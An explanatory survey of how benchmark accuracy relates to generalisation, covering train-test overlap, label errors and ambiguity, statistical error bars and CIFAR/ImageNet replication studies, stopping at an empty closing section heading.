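# Do accuracy benchmarks measure generalisation? Memorised patterns, ambiguous labels and tests with several plausible answers

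## What an accuracy score measures

A machine learning benchmark is a shared test that lets researchers compare models. To build one for sorting inputs into classes, researchers collect inputs such as photographs, scanned pages or sentences, attach one label to each, and split the collection in two. Developers train their models on the larger part and test them on the smaller part, the held-out split, which is not used in training. The usual score is single-label accuracy, the share of held-out items for which a model's top answer matches the label.

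People care about an accuracy score mostly because they take it as evidence of generalisation, meaning correct performance on inputs the model has not seen. But the score can also rise through memorisation, where a model gets an item right only because that item, or a close copy, was in its training data. The model may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label within one dataset but is unrelated to the intended task. The answer key, which is the set of stored labels, also contains mistakes and arbitrary choices, so a correct answer may be marked wrong and an incorrect one marked right.

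### How a benchmark is made, and what its score estimates

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether the work it funded was making progress. DARPA set concrete problems, published data for building models, and judged the results on data the builders had not seen. A modern benchmark, in their account, consists of a learning problem, a dataset with a fixed split between training and test data, a metric and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, which requires a model to name the handwritten digit in a small grey image. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it.

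The stored label is often called "ground truth". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques of benchmarking, lists this term alongside "gold" and "reference". The term overstates the label's reliability, because a label only records what some annotator, catalogue or procedure assigned to the item, and a second annotator might assign a different one.

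The case for trusting a held-out score is the case for trusting an opinion poll. If the test items are independent random draws from some source, the share that a model gets right among them estimates the share it would get right across the whole source. In symbols, for a model f and n test items x with stored labels y, the score is

A = (1/n) · (number of items with f(x) = y)

and it estimates the probability that f(X) = Y for a fresh pair (X, Y) from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the step. The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions can do, usually at the price of wider error bounds.

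In practice, the first condition is hard to meet. Benchmarks keep the same split for years, and developers who try many ideas and keep whatever scores well are choosing models partly by the test set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that this reuse, on the face of it, invalidates the statistical guarantee the held-out split was supposed to give.

One limit of the estimate is that the Y in the formula stands for a label produced in the same way as the test labels. If one in ten labels is wrong in the held-out split, and would be wrong in any further batch from the same annotators, all three conditions can still hold, and the score is then an excellent estimate of how often the model agrees with the annotators' labels, including the wrong ones.

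An accuracy score is also limited to the source of its test items. A score of 99% on forms from one post office shows that a digit classifier can read that post office's forms. No number of extra test items from that post office will show whether it can read bank cheques or forms from another country. Freiesleben and Zezulka reserve "generalization" for the inference to new items from the same source. They call the further step "extrapolation", which needs its own evidence that performance holds up on other data. In ordinary use, generalisation covers both, so a claim about it is clear only if it names the source of the new inputs.

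### Overlap between training and test items

A near-duplicate is a test item with a close copy in the training data, such as a second scan of the same page. Language models, which train on enormous amounts of web text, have a similar problem called contamination, where the training data contains test items, their answers or close paraphrases. In both cases, the test is no longer independent of the model.

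Let d be the share of test items that have a copy in the training data, a_seen a model's accuracy on those items, and a_new its accuracy on the rest. Then

A = d·a_seen + (1 − d)·a_new

Suppose the share of copied items, d, is 0.35. Model P gets 0.99 of the copied items right and 0.85 of the new ones, so its score is 0.35 × 0.99 + 0.65 × 0.85 = 0.899. Model Q gets 0.92 and 0.88, so its score is 0.35 × 0.92 + 0.65 × 0.88 = 0.894. P scores half a percentage point higher overall, but Q is the better choice for future inputs because it is three percentage points more accurate on new items.

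In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found an overlap of this size in the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents, where 35.2% of the test items have near-duplicates in the training data. About 10.5% of the benchmark's labels are also wrong, and its creators said its categories were not perfectly distinct.

The formula is equivalent to A = a_new + d·(a_seen − a_new). The second term is the amount by which overlap inflates the score over accuracy on new items, which is 4.9 points for P and 1.4 for Q. If both models gained equally from the copies, both scores would be too high by the same amount and the ranking would not change. The order reverses here because P gains much more. With these accuracies, the reversal also requires d to be above 0.30, since the two models tie at that value and Q leads below it.

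Memorisation may not account for all of a_seen − a_new, because items with copies in the training data may also be easier. A standard form that appears hundreds of times in an archive is likely to have a near-duplicate in training, and it is also likely to be easy to recognise. Retraining the same model without the copies and testing it on the same items would separate the two effects. Scoring the copied and uncopied items separately takes much less computation and is enough to get a_new, though only for new items from the same source.

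### Wrong labels and ambiguous inputs

An answer key can have two kinds of problem, which call for different treatment. A label error is a stored label that is wrong under the stated definition of the classes, such as a 9 stored for a clearly written 4. Label ambiguity occurs when more than one label is defensible for an input, such as a hasty stroke that could be a 1 or a 7. The 1 and the 7 are then that image's plausible label set, and the shares of human votes they receive are its label distribution.

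*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) divides these cases a little more finely, into careless mislabelling, items that have no clear label because the guidelines were vague, and items on which careful annotators legitimately disagree. Its toy example of legitimate disagreement is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would say no, but some regulators have said yes. Vague guidelines also produce ambiguity in the sense used here, since no label can be wrong under a definition that nobody wrote down. Unlike the ambiguity of the hasty stroke, this kind could be removed by a better guideline.

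Counting wrong labels together with incomplete ones can badly misstate how common either is. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the validation labels in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, are wrong, and that a further 30% of images show several labelled objects. The labels in this second group are correct but incomplete.

### What wrong keys do to a comparison

Let e be the share of test items whose stored label is wrong, t a model's accuracy on the correctly keyed items, and r the rate at which its answer matches the wrong label on the others. Then

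A = (1 − e)·t + e·r

The second term gives a model credit for reproducing errors in the answer key. A flawless model has t = 1 and r = 0, so it scores 1 − e, which is 0.90 when a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong. No model can score higher without reproducing some of the errors. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) reported an early case in email spam filtering, where labels from user feedback had higher error rates than the best filters. Errors in such labels inflate the measured error of a good filter and may hide its real error completely.

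When e = 0.10, a model M with t = 0.95 and r = 0.60 scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.915. A model N with t = 0.98 and r = 0.05 scores 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.887. M scores 2.8 points higher than N, and also higher than the flawless model.

The formula leaves some doubt about whether N is better than M, because a model that avoids the wrong key may still give another wrong answer. M can be right on at most 40% of the miskeyed items, so its true accuracy over the whole test is at most 0.895. N already has 0.882 from the correctly keyed items, so it is ahead if it gets more than 13% of the miskeyed items right. This is very likely, given that it gets 98% of the other items right.

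The reversal depends on M's habit of reproducing wrong keys, and random errors in the key would not produce it. Suppose the wrong labels are slips of the keyboard, scattered over the items without regard to their content and equally likely to land on any of the other classes. A model then matches a wrong key only when it makes a mistake of its own and happens to land on the same class. With K classes, and with t as its accuracy everywhere, this gives r = (1 − t)/(K − 1). Put that into the formula and the gap between two models becomes

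(t₁ − t₂) · (1 − e·K/(K − 1))

The bracket on the right is below one and is the same for every model. When e = 0.10, it is about 0.89 for sixteen classes and 0.80 for two. The gap between models therefore shrinks, but their order stays the same until the share of wrong keys reaches (K − 1)/K, or half for two classes.

| Answer key | Score of M | Score of N | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels | 0.950 | 0.980 | N by 3.0 points |
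| 10% wrong, at random, sixteen classes | 0.855 | 0.882 | N by 2.7 points |
| 10% wrong, M reproduces 60% of them and N 5% | 0.915 | 0.887 | M by 2.8 points |

This is why some statisticians worry little about noisy test labels. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many noisily labelled test items are equivalent to one perfectly labelled item, and found that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* goes further and says that, when annotators are unreliable, collecting just one noisy label per item is optimal for benchmarking. That is sensible advice for ranking models when the errors are random, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how often a model is right. With only one label per item, it is also impossible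 to distinguish a label error from an ambiguous input.

Errors in real answer keys are often systematic. If annotators consistently label a crossed 7 as a 4, the mistake appears in both the training data and the test data, and the model that fits the training labels most closely will repeat it at test time and be marked correct. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), removing suspected label errors from the training data did not improve the measured performance of a model that predicts which apps will disappear from Google's store. One explanation in the paper is that the test labels came from the same collection process, so a model trained on corrected labels is still marked wrong for some correct predictions. The result is only suggestive, because the paper gives two other explanations: the apps that all three error detectors flagged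 made up under 1% of the data, and many of them were difficult cases from which the model learned something useful. For cases where the labeller and the classifier are not independent, Lam and Stork give upper and lower bounds on the true error rate instead of a single estimate.

### What ambiguous items do to the best possible score

Suppose four fifths of a benchmark's items have one defensible label, and annotators split 60/40 between two labels on the rest. The builders store one randomly chosen vote per item, so the answer key has the more popular label on an ambiguous item 60% of the time. No model can infer from the input which vote was stored, so the best strategy on these items is always to give the more popular label. The highest possible expected accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92.

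A model that always gives the less popular of the two labels gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Neither model ever gives an answer that a reasonable annotator would reject, so the four-point difference between them measures skill at predicting annotators' votes.

The value of predicting the majority label depends on why the annotators disagreed. If a handwritten stroke could be a 1 or a 7, and 60% of such strokes were meant as 1s, then "1" is the better guess and a model that predicts it deserves its higher score. If a photograph shows a dog and a ball, and 60% of people mention the dog, both answers are correct, and a model that answers "dog" scores higher only because the test accepts one answer. The votes split the same way in both cases, so they can't show on their own whether the higher score is deserved.

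Voting does not remove the difficulty either. If the builders collect many votes and store the majority label, the model that always gives the popular label rises to 1.00 and the other falls to 0.80. The gap grows from four points to twenty, though neither model has changed. Both score 1.00 if the scoring rule accepts any label in the plausible set.

Ambiguity also distorts comparisons with people. If a person answers the ambiguous items from personal judgement, and those judgements split 60/40 like everyone else's, they match the stored vote with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, for a total accuracy of 0.904. The model, at 0.92, then appears to outperform people. Bowman and Dahl warn of this effect. A model can learn from the training labels what annotators typically choose, while the human baseline comes from people reporting what they think.

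The ceiling of 0.92 is an expected value, so a model can score somewhat above it by luck. On a test of 1,000 items, random variation in which votes the builders stored would typically move the best model's score by about 0.007. A score of 0.97 on such a test would need another explanation, most obviously that the model had memorised the answer key. This check requires an estimate of the ceiling. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) develops estimates for tasks with two classes. One method is to ask many labellers about each item and use the share choosing each label as a noisy measure of the label distribution. With only one vote per item, the share is always 0 or 1, so every item looks unanimous.

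### Sampling error of a difference

The points above would hold even for a test of unlimited size. Real tests are finite, so their scores also depend on which items were drawn. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation, and for a single accuracy A on n independent items it is √(A(1 − A)/n). On 10,000 items, the accuracies of models P and Q from the overlap example, 0.899 and 0.894, each have a standard error of about 0.003.

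The naive way to judge their difference is to combine the two errors as if each model had taken a separate test. This gives √(0.003² + 0.003²), or about 0.0043. The lead of 0.005 is then only slightly larger than its own standard error, and nobody should make much of it. But P and Q answered the same items, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using this. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the luck of the draw hits both and cancels in the difference. One takes the difference item by item and computes the standard error of those differences. For right-or-wrong scoring, let u be the share of items that only P gets right and v the share that only Q gets right. The lead is u − v, and its standard error is

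√((u + v − (u − v)²)/n)

If u = 0.0325 and v = 0.0275, the models differ on 6% of the items. The standard error falls to about 0.0024, and the 95% interval for P's lead, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from roughly 0.0002 to 0.0098. P's lead is now statistically significant, although Q is still the better model on new items. A significance test accounts for chance in which items were sampled, but it cannot detect overlap or a faulty answer key. Adding more items of the same kind would only make people more confident in the wrong ranking.

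*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the paired method for general use because it requires nothing extra once both models have answered the same questions. Leaderboards usually rank more than two models. For that case, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) links Miller's method to a more general test, which gives the same result as the paired interval when there are only two models.

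The formulas assume independent items, but many tests include several questions about the same passage, and those questions are not independent. DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of a DROP score was about three times as large as the simple formula gives. Several scans of the same page within a test split would have a similar effect.

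How large a test needs to be depends on the difference it is meant to detect. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to tell 80% accuracy from 81%, but that telling 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. The exact factor varies with how often the two models disagree. Needing more items to detect smaller differences is a problem for popular benchmarks, because as scores bunch together near the top, the remaining differences become harder to measure.

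Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, distinguish "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions the builders happened to pick. In a comparison of 22 language models, NIST's *New Report* notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim about generalisation, even to new questions from the same source, therefore needs the wider uncertainty interval that comes with generalized accuracy.

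Few benchmark papers report any interval. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim people base on it. They used keywords and the help of a language model to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 522. Then 29 experts read those and coded the 445 that qualified. Only 16.0% of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact matching against a stored answer was by far the most common scoring method. It was used for at least part of the test in 81.3% of the papers, and was the only method in 40.7%. The coding involved judgement, and agreement between reviewers on a sample of 46 papers was moderate (a chance-corrected 0.524, where 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies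 released without a conference paper.

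## CIFAR and ImageNet: memorised photographs and newly collected test sets

Much of the evidence about what held-out scores mean comes from three collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The two CIFAR datasets each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Their images are 32 pixels wide and come from Tiny Images, a set of about 80 million pictures gathered automatically from search engines. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers report accuracy on its validation set of 50,000 images, so "the ImageNet test set" here means that validation set.

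### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class, so that the images no longer helped to predict their labels. Standard image networks still reached zero training error, with the same settings used for the true labels. On the test images they did no better than guessing, which gives 90% error with ten classes. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, and test error rose towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

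Classical learning theory had trouble with this result. It bounds a model's error on new inputs from the same source by the training error plus a penalty for the flexibility of the models on offer. One standard penalty is the Rademacher complexity R, which measures how well those models can fit random labels. For two classes and m training items, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ training error + R + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

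If the models can fit any random labelling perfectly, R equals 1 and the bound on the error is slightly above 100%, which any model satisfies.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the experiment shows only that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak to explain why deep networks generalise, not that the networks can't generalise. With the true labels, the same networks had low error on both training and test images. Regularisation, which discourages overly complicated fits, does not explain the difference either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) quotes Zhang and colleagues' finding that it can help but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling error on new inputs.

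This result supports the use of held-out tests. Training accuracy was perfect whether or not there was anything to learn, and only accuracy on the test images distinguished the two cases. But the networks could also memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels, so if test photographs get into the training data, a network of this size can memorise them too.

### Memorising one photograph to recognise another

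Random labels show that networks can memorise, but not how much they do so when the labels are real. That takes a measure for individual items, and Vitaly Feldman proposed one in 2019. For a training item i, the counterfactual memorisation score is

mem(i) = P(correct on i when i is in the training set) − P(correct on i when i is left out)

where the probabilities run over the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. Networks will usually label an ordinary photograph of a bee correctly whether or not they trained on it, so its score is close to 0. If they get an odd photograph right 98% of the time with it in the training set and 10% of the time without it, it scores 0.88.

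Computing this directly means retraining many times without each item, which takes millions of training runs for 50,000 items. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used an estimate that needs far fewer runs. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so each item was missing from about 30% of the runs. For each item, they then compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. This took 2,000 runs for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100.

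About 32% of ImageNet's training photographs had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Some were mislabelled or highly ambiguous, and others were unusual but correct examples of their class. When Feldman and Zhang removed all of them and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of photographs at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised photographs therefore contribute more to test accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even with the mislabelled ones included.

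Feldman's explanation is that photographs have a long tail, meaning that rare and atypical cases together make up a large share of them. Suppose a tenth of all photographs belong to 5,000 rare types, each accounting for one photograph in 50,000, and a network can recognise a type only after seeing an example. In a training set of 50,000, about 37% of these types will appear exactly once. A network that did not learn from single examples would miss all of those and lose up to 3.7 points of accuracy on new photographs. Learning them requires memorisation, since nothing else in the training set supports the label. The network will also memorise mistakes, because it cannot distinguish a lone mislabelled photograph from a lone example of a rare type.

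If this is right, individual training photographs should strongly affect accuracy on particular test photographs. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which including a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. The pairs included 888 different test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. Retraining without the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. This drop accounts for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

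Some of this benefit is an artefact of overlap between the training and test sets. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of the image pairs behind them looked alike but came from different series. Held-out accuracy includes both kinds of success, but a benchmark should reward a network for using one training example to recognise a new photograph of a rare beetle, not for recognising the same photograph again.

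Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a network memorises, but not whether it needs to. They gave every training image a second, random label and attached a small extra output layer, or head, to predict it. The rest of the network trained only on the real labels, so the head could succeed only if the network's internal description of an image kept details specific to that image. On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, the head predicted about 70% correctly.

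They then compared this measure with the Feldman scores, image by image, on CIFAR-100 and found almost no correlation (0.08). Independent repeats of the random-label measure correlated at about 0.9, so noise does not explain the result. Becker and colleagues argue that the Feldman score measures whether the rest of the training set is enough to classify an image. A network may store the details of an ordinary photograph, but the photograph still scores zero because the network would have classified it correctly without training on it. Two nearly identical training photographs also score low, because the network can learn from one what it needs to classify the other. The Feldman score is still more relevant for interpreting a benchmark, because it identifies the memorisation that changes answers.

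The same head can also suppress memorisation, if training penalises the network whenever the head gets a random label right. On ImageNet this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when the training data cover a class thinly and hurts when they cover it well. Two further experiments fit that account:

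- When they trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, the benefit of the penalty disappeared.
- On a version of ImageNet with deliberately rare classes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.

The gain on ImageNet is harder to interpret. Penalising the last layer pushed memorisation into earlier layers, and penalising all twelve layers suppressed it throughout but did not improve accuracy. Copies of training images in the CIFAR-100 test set explain part of the loss there, since the penalty reduced accuracy less on a version without them.

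### Test photographs with copies in the training data

Barz and Denzler (2019) made that version in *Do We Train on Test Data?*. They trained a network on the CIFAR training images, used its internal features to find the closest training image to each test image, and sorted the pairs by distance. One annotator inspected the pairs and stopped after twenty in a row were clearly different. Barz and Denzler counted exact copies, differently processed versions of the same camera shot, and pairs so similar that the difference shows only at second glance.

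By this count, 891 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100 and 286 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-10 had a counterpart in the training data. The paper's headline figures of 10% and 3.3% also include duplicates within the test set. Such figures depend on how similar two images must be to qualify as duplicates. Barz and Denzler mention that another team put the share for CIFAR-10 at 8%.

ResNet-110, a standard network, misclassified none of the copied test images in CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of those in CIFAR-100, against 5.3% and 26.1% on the full test sets. Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new images from Tiny Images and tested six architectures again. Error rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The only change in ranking was on CIFAR-10, where two networks that had been 0.01 points apart, a difference of one test image, swapped places.

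These figures imply that removing the copies explains only part of the rise in error. On the original CIFAR-100 test, ResNet-110 made about 2,605 errors, only 26 of them on copied images, so its error on the other 9,109 images was 28.3%. Removing the copies should therefore raise the error by about 2.3 points, but it rose by 3.2, so the replacement pictures must have been harder than the originals, with an error of at least 34%. Harder pictures account for most of the increase on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-110 got 5.4% of the uncopied originals wrong and at least 15% of the replacements.

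A network that had memorised the CIFAR-100 training set and guessed on everything else would score only about 10%, so copies alone can't explain a high score. But they can change which of two models ranks higher when their scores are a point or two apart. All six architectures had enough capacity to memorise the entire training set, so their stable order is weak evidence about networks with less capacity. Barz and Denzler suspect that the copies may have kept some such networks from being published, because a network that generalised just as well but memorised less would have scored worse.

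Overlap can also be negligible. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) removed fewer than 50,000 of the 300 million images used to train its largest model because they matched test images. In a separate check, it left the training data as it was and removed the near-duplicates from the test sets instead, and accuracy barely changed.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Replacing the duplicates left at least 90% of each CIFAR test set unchanged. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected entirely new test sets. By then researchers had been competing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years, often tuning their models on the test images they reported results on. New images from the same sources would show whether the gains extended beyond those test sets.

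For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues went back to Tiny Images and matched the keywords behind each class to keep the same mix of subjects. Two of them labelled the images, following the instructions given to the original student labellers. The resulting test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 candidate pictures for a class and selected those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

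The grids also contained original ImageNet test images, so the researchers could measure how often workers picked them. The researchers then drew ten new pictures per class, matching the selection frequencies of the originals, and removed wrong pictures by hand. The resulting test set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images. Both the original and the new set still contain some wrong labels and some pictures of several objects.

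Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models still ranked in almost the same order as on the original test sets.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 → 14 |
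| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 → 24 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 → 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 → 64 |

A straight line summarises each set of results well. In percentage points, the fits are

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 · original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 · original accuracy − 20.2

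A CIFAR-10 model's error rate on the new test set is about 1.7 times its rate on the original, plus 3.7 percentage points. For ImageNet, it is 1.1 times the original rate plus about 9 points. Recht and colleagues also measured top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts a model as right if the stored label is among its five best guesses. The best model fell from 96% on the original test set to 90% on the new one, a loss equal to about five years of progress on ImageNet.

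### Why the scores fell

Chance can't plausibly explain the lower scores on the new images, because with 10,000 images sampling error is at most about one point either way at the 95% level. Recht and colleagues were left with two possible causes. The first is an adaptivity gap, in which years of tuning on the same test images made the old scores too high. The second is a distribution gap, in which the new images differ systematically from the old ones despite the care taken to match them.

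Both lines have a slope above one, so each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. Overfitting to the test set should instead produce diminishing returns, because later models have had more tuning and more of their apparent progress should disappear on new images. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take little compute, and it has probably seen more tuning than ImageNet, but it showed no extra sign of overfitting.

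The slope is weaker evidence than it looks, and a simple model that Recht and colleagues offer for the straight lines shows why. Give each model a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a model's accuracy is

A = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

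If we apply the inverse of Φ to the accuracies, the results on any two such test sets lie on a straight line. The models rank in the same order on both sets, because the order depends only on s. If the new set is harder and lowers every transformed score by 0.5, a model with 90% on the old test gets about 78% on the new one, and a model with 80% gets about 63%. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 15, although neither has overfitted and neither is more robust than its skill implies. A harder test could therefore by itself produce a slope of 1.5, and mild overfitting could reduce that slope to 1.2 without anyone noticing.

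*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* also acknowledges that tuning might have made all models lose about the same number of points, which comparing the models would not reveal. The clean test would use a second random sample from the original collection, kept hidden for years, but nobody had kept one for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

Recht and colleagues found direct evidence for a distribution gap by drawing two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures as their matched set, using different rules for selection frequency. When they took only pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked, accuracy was 3.2 points below the original test, compared with 11.8 points below for the matched set. With the ten most often picked pictures in each class, it was 2.1 points above. Changing the selection rule therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the whole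 range of accuracies among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. The labels in all three sets had passed the same checks.

This was puzzling because workers had picked the matched pictures slightly more often than the originals, 73% of the time against 71%, so the matched set should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the discrepancy to a statistical error. A selection frequency based on ten workers is a noisy estimate, and the best guess at the picture's true frequency also depends on where the picture came from. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their pictures for agreement among workers, while the new candidates came from unfiltered search results.

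An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that workers pick clear pictures 90% of the time and doubtful ones 50% of the time, and that clear pictures make up 80% of ImageNet but only 20% of the Flickr pool. Take a picture that eight out of ten workers picked. If it came from ImageNet, it is clear with probability 0.95, and the average true frequency of such pictures is 0.88. If it came from Flickr, the figures are 0.52 and 0.71. The Flickr picture is therefore harder on average, even though the same share of workers picked it.

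Engstrom and colleagues work out a smoother version of this model. If the true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, matching with n workers per picture gives a mixture of the two. The Flickr distribution's share of the mixture is (α + β)/(n + α + β), which is 29% with α = β = 2 and ten workers. Adding workers reduces this share but never brings it to zero.

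They then had 40 new workers judge each picture, and the order of the two sets reversed. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. The first study's data were consistent with this, because accuracy fell by 14 points instead of 12 when the sets were matched using five workers per picture rather than ten. Engstrom and colleagues reweighted ImageNet-V2 so that its true selection frequencies matched those of the original. This cut the gap to 5.7 points using the 40 raw judgements, and to 4.6 after a standard correction for the remaining noise. Their final estimate is that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point fall remain unexplained.

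Most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet therefore came from the replica being harder than its makers intended. Overfitting could explain at most the remaining 3.6 points, and other small differences between the sets could explain some or all of those. The drop does show that models get more pictures wrong when people agree less about them, but it isn't evidence that models fail on new photographs of the same difficulty.

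Engstrom and colleagues' correction applies only to ImageNet, and the fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less well understood. In a small experiment by Recht and colleagues, people did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images as on the old ones, including those that were hardest for the models. The images that Barz and Denzler added suggest that new pictures from Tiny Images tend to be harder for networks. ResNet-110's error rate on the added images was at least 15%, close to its 14.8% on CIFAR-10.1.

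### What the rankings support

The best argument for benchmarks is that the ranking of the models held up through all of this. This suggests that a model with a higher score on the old test will usually do better on new images too, even if its exact accuracy on them can't be predicted.

Later studies of other data found similar results. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, has something close to the hidden second test sample that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lacked. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition, but the final ranking uses another part that they can't tune on. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores for more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues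 found that accuracy on new sources had a close to linear relationship with accuracy on the original source. This held for many kinds of model, and for satellite images and wildlife photographs. The relationship was weaker in some cases, including tissue slides from different hospitals, so a good rank on one source is strong evidence of a good rank on some new sources but poor evidence for others.

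*ImageNot* (2024) goes further from the original data, using a collection of noisy pictures from the web built to match ImageNet in size but differ from it as much as possible in other ways. The researchers trained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy on either collection also predicted well how a network would do on CIFAR-10 after further training there. Because each network was trained anew, the result supports the claim that architectures and training methods that work well on ImageNet will also work well on other pictures. It does not show that a network already trained on ImageNet will classify those pictures accurately.

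Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the random-label experiment, has built a general argument on these findings. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase repeated in the introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). According to statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but researchers put them on the internet and the field advanced anyway. Hardt's explanation, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though accuracies do not, which makes rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

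This is a good reason to use ImageNet to choose between architectures. ImageNet accuracy is less useful for predicting how often a classifier will be wrong, since the same model scored 83% on one set of ImageNet-style photographs and 72% on another. It also does not reliably rank models with similar scores. PNASNet-large led NASNet-large by 0.4 points on the original test, but the two tied at 72.2% on the new one. Most of the agreement between the old and new rankings comes from pairs of models whose scores are much further apart.

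Hardt does not expect benchmarks for language models to be as stable. Many of them combine scores from a range of tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models can change the order at the top. Training data is a more basic difference. ImageNet-era architectures were mostly trained on the same images, which prepared them equally for the test. Language models are trained on huge web collections that outsiders cannot inspect, and a worse model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same further training on the task before testing it. The comparison then shows which model does best after the same training, which may not be the one that works best as released.

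## ImageNet relabelled: images with several correct labels

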